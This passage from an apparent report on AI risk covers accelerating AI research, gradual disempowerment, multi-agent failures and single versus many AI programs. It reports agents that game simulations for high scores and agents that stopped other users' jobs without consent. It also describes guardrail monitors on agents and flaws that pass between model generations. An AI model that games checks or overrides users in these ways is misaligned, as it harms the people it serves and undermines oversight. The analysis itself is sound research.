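Here N is the number of fragments and p is the probability the model assigned to fragment x_i given the fragments before it. Perplexity is e^L if the logarithm is natural, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 3 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely continuations.

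OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent.

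These data show that the models improved faster, but not who or what improved them. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop to AI systems doing research. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

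Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists this as one of the drawbacks of using loss to limit development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A company could therefore build a much better automated researcher while holding its models' loss constant.

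#### The November forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked what METR's findings imply for the next two years. From METR's estimates, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent. They stress that this is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on inputs other than labor.

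Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, while extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI adds to their work gives mid-2028. Their fuller model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if it must also match a slower rate in May.

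METR's assessment influenced these forecasts more than anything else did, so they do not independently confirm it. They show what would follow if METR's estimate is right and the trend continues.

### What could slow AI research down

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. In a simplified version, an improvement of size g leads to a further one of size rg, where r is the combined strength of the three stages. If r stays above 1, each improvement is larger than the last. If r is one half, each improvement is half the size of the last, and together they approach a total of 2g.

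A shortage of computing power could keep r low. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a thousand AI researchers waiting for the same machines may not achieve much more than a hundred. Davidson rejects the strongest version of this objection because, he says, progress has nearly doubled in pace even though the growth of computing has not sped up. He still thinks computing could become a bottleneck later, and that an accelerating loop is far from inevitable. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so people outside the company cannot check the reasoning on this important point.

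Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did, on average, from 2021 to 2025. METR's estimate of the speedup in progress is closer to twofold. The two figures cover different periods, and lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, but the gap suggests that writing code was only one of the limits on research.

AI also still lacks judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon choose the direction of research, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about hidden flaws. In the example of the deleted training data, a person chose the direction and the system only carried out a routine task.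 METR similarly said in its May review that Anthropic had neglected the risk from a substantial speedup short of full automation.

Naam (2026) raises another objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. Forecasters extrapolating from METR's chart put the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that the gap is growing. This should lower confidence in forecasts for particular months of 2027. It also casts some doubt on the twofold speedup, which METR also estimated largely from benchmarks.

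Automating AI research could be a problem even if it never leads to runaway progress. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and thinks society could not cope with that. If the AI made changes twice as fast as it does today, reviewers who can now read all of them would have to skip half, unless the company hired more reviewers or gave the job to another AI system.

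### Why a materials laboratory is different

Experiments in AI research produce a new AI model that can do research itself. A laboratory's closed loop can look similar, but the A-Lab's robots produce lithium compounds. After 352 samples, the agents had more data about these compounds, while GPT-5 itself had not changed.

Laboratory loops also have a speed limit that better AI cannot remove. Suppose that thinking and preparation take up a fraction p of each cycle, and AI makes that part s times faster. The whole cycle then becomes

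$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast, which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). At the Advanced Light Source, the agent sped up the preparation, but the measurements still took about an hour. If the preparation used to take three hours, then p is three-quarters, and even an infinitely fast agent could not make the work more than four times as fast. In the A-Lab, an average heating cycle of 21 hours allows at most eight rounds a week in which each result informs the next. More furnaces would add samples to each round without adding rounds.

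Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect this problem to grow. As AI makes hypotheses very easy to produce, the backlog shifts to testing them in the laboratory. Physicists must compete for time on machines that took years to build, while materials scientists may need scarce elements from a handful of suppliers. In medicine, a proposed drug often needs a decade of trials, and automation cannot supply the volunteers. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite much better computational tools.

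AI research has physical limits too. Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest training runs at three to four months, much longer than an overnight furnace experiment. AI research is therefore not faster than other sciences at every step, and some physics simulations may finish sooner than a test of a new model. A science program that automated mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in minutes, could have a very fast research loop without making its AI any better at building AI. The closed-doors argument depends mostly on whether the results are used to build the next AI researcher.

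Science programs can still pass on some mistakes. Genesis is meant to train scientific models on shared data, and if the A-Lab's doubtful X-ray identifications had gone into that data, a model could have learned them as facts. But a chemist elsewhere could make the same material and measure it. This check weakens when researchers replace experiments with simulations. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting faults in a simulation to earn a high score without solving the real problem.

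### Whether the argument applies to a national program

The argument only partly applies to a program like Genesis. Its agents mostly run on commercial models that the suppliers used first, so the program is rarely the first to use the most capable AI. It does have privileged access to equipment, and some of its laboratories do secret work on nuclear weapons, but its projects in physics and materials do not use AI to build better AI. In biology, secrecy could hide an extremely dangerous accident or weapon even without such a feedback loop. One of the October awards is for microchip design, which could eventually make AI cheaper to train, but this would be slow because the chips have to be manufactured and installed.

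Defenders of science programs can add that scientific models have narrow abilities and limited access. Stix and colleagues largely agree, since they consider small, specialized systems less likely to pose severe risks in most cases and limit their own argument to highly advanced systems with broad abilities. But Genesis increasingly uses a general agent to direct the narrow tools, and a change of permissions can widen its access in an afternoon. Stix and colleagues also make exceptions, including one for models that monitor other AI systems. If such a model fails, however specialized it is, the other systems' failures go unnoticed.

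The difference would disappear if a national program trained its own general models and had its AI agents do the research. The agents would write the training code, select the data and help judge whether the new model was good enough to replace them. Genesis already has some of the computing and agent software this would take, and the provision for "self-improving" models would permit it. A government could also gain this ability by taking over or merging with an AI company. Stix and colleagues do not analyze that possibility, but they say many of their concerns, including those about unchecked power, would still apply. Classification could add to the risk by excluding outside evaluators such as METR.

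Genesis could also receive a hidden flaw without doing any AI research of its own. If a flaw arose in a supplier's internal research and passed into the models the supplier sells, a national laboratory would install it with the next update. The operator at the Advanced Light Source could refuse a bad command without knowing about the flaw, but there is no such safeguard when an agent writes an analysis that nobody checks.

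## The view that the greatest danger lies in wide deployment

Ordinary offices produce far more unchecked AI work than national laboratories do, and some researchers consider this everyday use the greater danger. Most of them expect trouble to come from many decisions that each look sensible, such as an insurer letting its AI agent settle small claims without a clerk, rather than from one AI system seizing power.

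Proponents of this view describe three mechanisms. People may hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, small harms may build up until society cannot absorb a shock, and many AI agents interacting may produce a result that none of them aimed for. All three could happen at once. Only the third has much experimental evidence, and those experiments are recent and rather artificial.

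### Handing over decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues start from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because a company cannot run without staff and an army cannot fight without soldiers. The argument then goes like this:

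1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human labor and judgment in one job after another.
2. Organizations that use it outcompete those that do not, so reluctant ones follow.
3. Institutions need people less and therefore have less reason to serve them.
4. Deliberate influence weakens too, because people have less money to spend and understand less of what they are voting on.
5. The problem spreads between institutions. Companies that no longer depend on workers, for example, can use their wealth to shape the law.
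6. Eventually people lack the resources and influence to reverse the process.

This can happen even if the AI is aligned and nobody chooses the outcome. Suppose the insurer's agent first drafts replies, then settles claims under $500, then settles nearly all of them. The insurer's prices fall, and its competitors copy it. Ten years later, the clerks who knew how to judge a claim have retired, and nobody has trained replacements. The company can still switch the agent off, but it could not then pay its customers' claims.

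Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to taxation. A government funded by income tax has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content, because their work pays for it. A government funded by oil needs them much less, and many such countries, which political scientists call rentier states, are notably unresponsive to their citizens. If AI companies took over most paid work, a government that once taxed ten million workers might instead tax a few dozen companies. Everyone would still have a vote, but the treasury would hardly suffer if the schools got worse, and a finance minister forced to choose between the voters and the companies would have a strong reason to favor the companies.

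The obvious remedy is to tax the companies heavily and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the whole burden onto the state, whose reasons to serve people have weakened. This is a good answer, but the oil analogy only partly supports it. Norway has had enormous oil revenue for decades and remains accountable to its voters, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Other countries with strong institutions might also stay accountable after their tax base changes.

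The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this worry in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which explains how people could lose control while every indicator improved. AI is good at pursuing whatever its users can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, but the users want something harder to measure, such as safety. As AI does more of society's work, the measured results diverge from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to tell. Christiano also described a faster failure, in which systems that seek influence spread because they perform well, and then many of them fail together during a crisis. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition is enough to cause the loss of control without such systems.

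### Small harms that add up

Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. Writers on AI have mostly imagined this as one sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that it could also be "accumulative". In this scenario, separate AI problems each damage one part of society, such as the news or the labor market. The damage spreads to other parts of society that depend on these, and the problems begin to reinforce one another. Society gets worse at repairing itself, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

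Electricity grids, one of her examples of spreading failure, illustrate lost resilience. If ten power stations each run at 70 percent of capacity and one fails, the other nine can take over its load by running at 78 percent. If all ten run at 95 percent, the other nine would have to run at about 106 percent, so they fail as well. The same initial breakdown spreads in the second case because the grid had already lost most of its spare capacity, and customers would have noticed nothing while it was disappearing.

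Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made people distrust the news, criminals have broken into household devices, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and the earlier distrust makes it harder to restore order because many do not believe official announcements. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

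The scenario shows that such a path is coherent, but not how likely it is. Its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not isolate how much the slow damage contributes. A smaller shock would have been a better illustration.

Some people closer to the industry share the general expectation. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, considers several ways advanced AI could go badly for the world. He guesses that the most likely bad outcome is a "hot mess" with no single cause. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

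### Results that no agent aimed at

Wide deployment also leads agents with different owners to interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) groups the possible failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though all of them could have done better by cooperating. In collusion, agents cooperate where the public wants them to compete, as when pricing software at rival gas stations keeps prices high.

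Their best-known example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading programs bought and sold much faster than people could follow. Each program reacted to price changes that the others had helped to cause, and the others then reacted to its trades. Trading volume rose to almost eight times what it had been in the same period the day before. Later studies concluded that the fast trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not start it. Most prices recovered that afternoon. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades, but most of the places where AI agents now interact have no authority that can intervene in this way.

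AI agents can fail to coordinate even when they are not acting quickly or greedily. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in only two. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is very old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. But each model followed its own rules correctly, so a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and likewise say that single-agent tests cannot predict how agents will behave together.

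In a 2021 essay on multipolar failure (failure in a world with many powerful AI systems and no dominant one), Andrew Critch explained why fixing individual agents might not help. He imagined automated companies that trade mostly with each other and grow too quickly for human boards to follow. If one company slows down out of caution, another takes its business. The process continues whichever company or AI fills each role, so aligning any single AI system with its owner would not stop it. Critch's essay gave an economic mechanism for Christiano's worry, and Kulveit and colleagues later extended similar reasoning to governments and culture.

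Agents could also gain new abilities by interacting. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. For example, four agents could together write a financial report that none could write alone: one searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Since developers test models one at a time, a network of agents might acquire a dangerous ability without anyone testing for it. If the network then caused harm, responsibility would be spread over so many owners that it might be impossible to assign.

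The patchwork idea looks weaker than it did in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by noting that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours, a limit the best public models have since far exceeded. One current agent could probably write the whole financial report. But a network of strong agents would still be harder to test than any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues mainly propose letting agents trade only inside controlled markets, insulated from the open internet, with a person checking any output that affects the outside world. The insurer's agent already sends letters to real customers, so applying this proposal to much of today's use would mean undoing wide deployment.

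### Experiments on groups of agents

Two experiments from late 2026 compared groups of agents with a single agent on the same work. All the agents in one experiment had the same owner and goal, while each agent in the other served a different person.

#### Teams that leave safety to someone else

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built teams from nine copies of one model. One copy acted as manager and divided the job into eight parts, and each of the other copies wrote the code for one part. The coders could not message each other.

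In the main task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis. On that budget, even perfect software could select only 14 people for treatment, half of those who needed it, so the agents had to decide how far to overspend to save lives.

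The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. On a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points. An operator can therefore infer little from a good result on one task about how a team will do on another.

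Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis software, noticed that it would miss patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors, the difference fell to four points. This is decent evidence, but it has weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts could see how each run had ended, which may have biased its answers even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

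Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only partly with some models. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for its safety, with permission to change anybody's code. In the sepsis task this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

A company or national laboratory that runs its own agents could easily adopt that remedy. It would not help much when the agents belong to different people, because nobody has the authority to appoint the safety lead.

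#### One agent for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied that harder situation. It gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource, in 77 scenarios with up to five models from three developers. For comparison, one coordinating agent served all the users. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other.

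| What the users shared | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

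In a fourth setting, people shared a food order or a travel booking, and one of them had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. With separate agents, the request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent had taken it in before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent.

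Larger groups did worse with the computing budget, partly because so many agents did nothing. When the group grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. The GPT and Qwen agents were too active, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, so an operator who looked only at the group's score would reward it.

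Changes to instructions or software can narrow the gap. In the clinic, the agents often avoided moving routine appointments and instead offered urgent patients a waiting list or a later day. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success from 71 percent to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's original score. In the food and travel setting, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when the researchers simply ran them again. But these changes required control of the clinic's procedures or the ordering platform, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared spaces that arise on their own may have no leader or common rules.

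Another experiment suggests that using many copies of one model can be a problem in itself. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents received the same information about a shared resource and each decided whether to request it. A group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.00 on average. The average was 5.12 when every agent in a group also received the same number in its prompt, and 7.25 when each received a different number. The total number of requests hardly changed. The different numbers presumably gave identical agents a reason to choose differently, making them less likely to request the resource or hold back at the same time. Another model, Haiku, requested the resource whichever numbers it received.

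All of these groups were small, and the researchers designed the simulations to create tension over a limited resource or between two goals. The simulations show that a group can behave badly even when each agent in it behaves well, but not how often this happens among thousands of agents on the open internet or how serious the results are.

### How long a capability stays in few hands

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. It cannot do this with a downloadable model, also called an open-weight model, because deleting the original file does not remove the copies people have made. Those copies run on other people's computers, where the developer cannot monitor their use, block a user or install a repair. Users can also retrain the model to answer requests that it used to refuse, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.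 A license can forbid this, but it does not stop people who are willing to violate it. A recall would also depend on users' cooperation, and someone who downloaded a model in order to misuse it has no reason to give it up.

The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps them off most home computers. But the expense is not much of an obstacle to a state or a well-funded criminal group, and many others can rent the hardware.

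The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate a gap of about three months at the start of December. The leading downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October. Raschka compared downloadable models with publicly available closed models, so his figure leaves out the time a new model spends inside the company before release. One developer may therefore have a capability to itself for longer than three months, but once the capability is public, anyone may be able to download something similar within perhaps three to seven months.

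This limits what restrictions on public chatbots can achieve. Barak thinks refusing to answer questions about weapons can "buy time", and wants governments to use that time to build defenses such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A central science program would face the same problem if it published the weights of a model trained on dangerous biological data, but could still withdraw the model if it had kept them private.

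### Whether society would push back

The most natural objection is that gradual harms leave time to correct course. People who lose their jobs can vote, strike and sue long before they lose all influence. Barak does not think a democracy could have a permanent underclass, because its government would have to respond to widespread economic pain among voters.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more general criticism that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People form opinions about a technology, organize for or against it, and change what happens next. Jedlička therefore considers the gradual scenarios unlikely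 to unfold as described.

This is a serious problem for the argument about handing over decisions, which holds only if institutions fail to respond effectively for many years. It is less of a problem for Kasirzadeh's argument, because her diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries and her claim that the capacity for repair wears down could be true even of a society that tries hard to repair itself.

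Kulveit and colleagues expected the reply that people would notice. Noticing may not be enough, because a firm or country that holds back loses ground to those that do not. The usual means of pushing back may also be among the first to weaken. A strike, for instance, works only while the employer needs the strikers. Barak is unsure how fast societies react, since governments responded within weeks to COVID-19 but have been very slow on climate change. He worries that AI may be more like climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". If voters did demand that a capability be withdrawn, anyone might already be able to download it.

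Resistance to AI can also cause harm. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social break, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology itself does. If he is right, a gradual loss of human power is less likely, but the future still doesn't look safe. Some defenders of wide deployment instead expect broad use to make society more resilient.

Several premises remain untested. Nobody knows whether institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed people's work, since even the most oil-dependent governments still rely on human soldiers, police and officials. Nobody has shown that separate AI harms multiply each other rather than add up, and Kasirzadeh herself calls for simulations to examine this. The experiments on groups of agents need checking against real deployments, and even tests of single agents are not yet dependable. When Li and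 colleagues ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks, the agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from zero to one, about what chance would produce.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the drift directly, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and capital. This would show how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. An individual institution can test that. The insurer could switch off its agent for one week a year and see whether its staff can still settle claims.

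## Whether one supervised program would be safer than many independent ones

A developer cannot recall a downloaded model, and no regulator can watch every insurer that gives an AI agent a login. Some people conclude that very few organizations, perhaps only one, should build the most capable AI, under close government supervision. Others think a single program would be more dangerous than the many it replaced, and would rather keep many developers and prepare society for their failures.

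Most of this debate is about a single project to build AGI, which would be far more drastic than Genesis. Genesis pays hundreds of teams to use AI that companies have built, and it doesn't stop anyone from building more. The arguments would also apply to a central science program if it trained its own general models or became the only place where scientists could use such models.

### The case for one program

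A single program has fewer places to guard. The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the smallpox virus, and inspectors can visit both. If 40 laboratories kept it, inspectors would have to check the freezers, locks and employees at each one.

A single program also has less reason to hurry. A company that spends six months on extra safety tests may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare this pressure with the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides accepted a risk of nuclear war to gain an advantage. They want governments to coordinate and do not propose a single program. They also say that competition favors AI that acts on its own. Advocates of a single program can therefore argue that a supervised program with no competitors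 could choose a safer design that customers might not pay for.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and some means of acting to be dangerous in the way people fear, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

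The system has two parts. A world model looks at data and proposes theories that could explain them. It gives each theory a weight that depends on how well the theory predicts the data and how briefly someone could write it down:

$$P(T\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here D is the data, T is a theory and ℓ(T) is the theory's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight. A theory with a hidden agenda would need extra bits to describe the agenda, and ten extra bits would divide its weight by 1,024.

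The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

Suppose a chemist asks whether heating a new powder to 900°C will release a toxic gas, and two theories fit the data equally well. Under the shorter theory, the chance is 1 percent. Under the other, which is two bits longer, it is 40 percent. The longer theory gets a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8 percent. Nothing in ordinary training makes a model keep both theories. A model that happened to settle on the shorter one would answer 1 percent without indicating any uncertainty.

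Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model, which learns to continue whatever people write. It would take a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether the sentence is true. Given the A-Lab's 2023 paper, for example, it should consider both that the robots could have made dozens of new materials and that someone could have misread the X-ray data.

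The supervised program would keep no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder for a lasting plan to form. Its answers could still influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Users could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

The main doubt is whether anyone can build the system at full size. No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. More computing power should make the approximation more accurate, and Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer as it grows. But the guarantee holds only with unlimited computing power, and a real system might miss the one theory that predicts a disaster. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, these methods had been tried only on theories in particular fields, short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

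#### A guardrail on other systems

A Scientist AI could also check the actions of ordinary AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 5 percent, it would not let the agent heat the powder. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In the short term they would adapt an existing language model, which would have some of the faults of imitation that the full design should avoid.

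Someone also has to choose the limit, and a limit on the risk of each action can be misleading. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm. Every action would pass a limit of one in 50,000, yet the agent would cause serious harm about once every ten days.

### Whether a laboratory agent fits the design

In Bengio and colleagues' basic design for research, the Scientist AI proposes experiments and people carry them out or simulate them. An agent that chooses and runs its own experiments does not fit this design. The Scientist AI favors experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories. If two theories are equally likely, a result that rules one out provides one bit of information, but an experiment for which both predict the same result provides none. The new results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

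The cycle in the A-Lab's glovebox looks similar, but its agents had a goal and received the results directly. Bengio and colleagues warn that continually feeding a Scientist AI the results of its own suggestions would turn it into an agent.

They would still allow narrow agents, including one that operates robots for drug discovery. Such an agent would have little knowledge outside its field and could act only through its own equipment, and a Scientist AI could check its proposals. The A-Lab's agents can also act only through their own equipment, but they run on GPT-5, which has extensive knowledge of almost every subject.

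A laboratory could come closer to the design by having a person approve each batch. The A-Lab's slow furnaces allow at most eight successive rounds a week, so approving every batch would take a chemist very little time. The same rule would take much more time in automated AI research, where many experiments are short programs that finish in minutes.

A central program would be free to adopt this design but might not. Genesis has no competitor that could take its customers, but its long-term plans still include agents that act on their own.

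### The case for many programs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting those products. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

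They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for instance, are cautious because of experiences like the one with a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis but not much help to the doctor.

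If harm comes mainly from how people use AI, the best place to stop it is where the AI's output is used. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can detect suspicious patterns and a bank can question an odd transfer. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI and whose most extreme form would be a single program.

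Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it creates single points of failure. If society relies on keeping a model locked up, it has little other protection when the model's safety training fails or someone steals it. And if most applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness can use it against all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but argues that "safety is error correction". He says medicine and aviation became safer because many people could find mistakes and challenge the experts. He wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could use the most capable models and have enough computing power to work on them.

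The history of the A-Lab supports him, since the scientists who questioned its new materials were outsiders. But people can correct an error only if they survive it, and they might not survive the escape of a pathogen. His commons would also need a lot of pooled computing and a central body to allocate it. In that respect it would be rather like the platform that the Genesis order describes, but an important difference is that nobody would have to give up independent research to use it.

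### Racing

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most careful comparison of the two remedies. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, presents the paper as a rough note and says it is unsure of the conclusions.

It accepts that a single Western project would face less pressure from Western competitors, but doubts that the difference would be large, because teams inside one project can race each other. Competition also has some benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. And regulation could slow several companies without merging them.

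Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident about regulation. Careless companies once had an advantage in the American meatpacking, steamboat and airline industries, and regulation largely ended this by making companies pay for the harm they caused. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while the less careful Cruise lost its license and then shut down. They concede that social media turned out differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm.

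Harm from a hidden flaw in an AI model seems closer to harm from social media than to a car accident, because it is hard to trace. When a car hits someone, investigators know which company built it. If an AI system passes a flaw to its successor and the successor gives bad advice two years later, investigators may never find the cause.

A merger's effect on competition with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has more time to slow down when its models become dangerous, and Forethought notes that pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the lead. But China might pool its own in response. For example, if a merger extended an American lead from three months to six, and a Chinese merger then recovered four, the United States would have given up its independent companies and ended up with a shorter lead than it started with. A government that had justified the merger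 as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop development.

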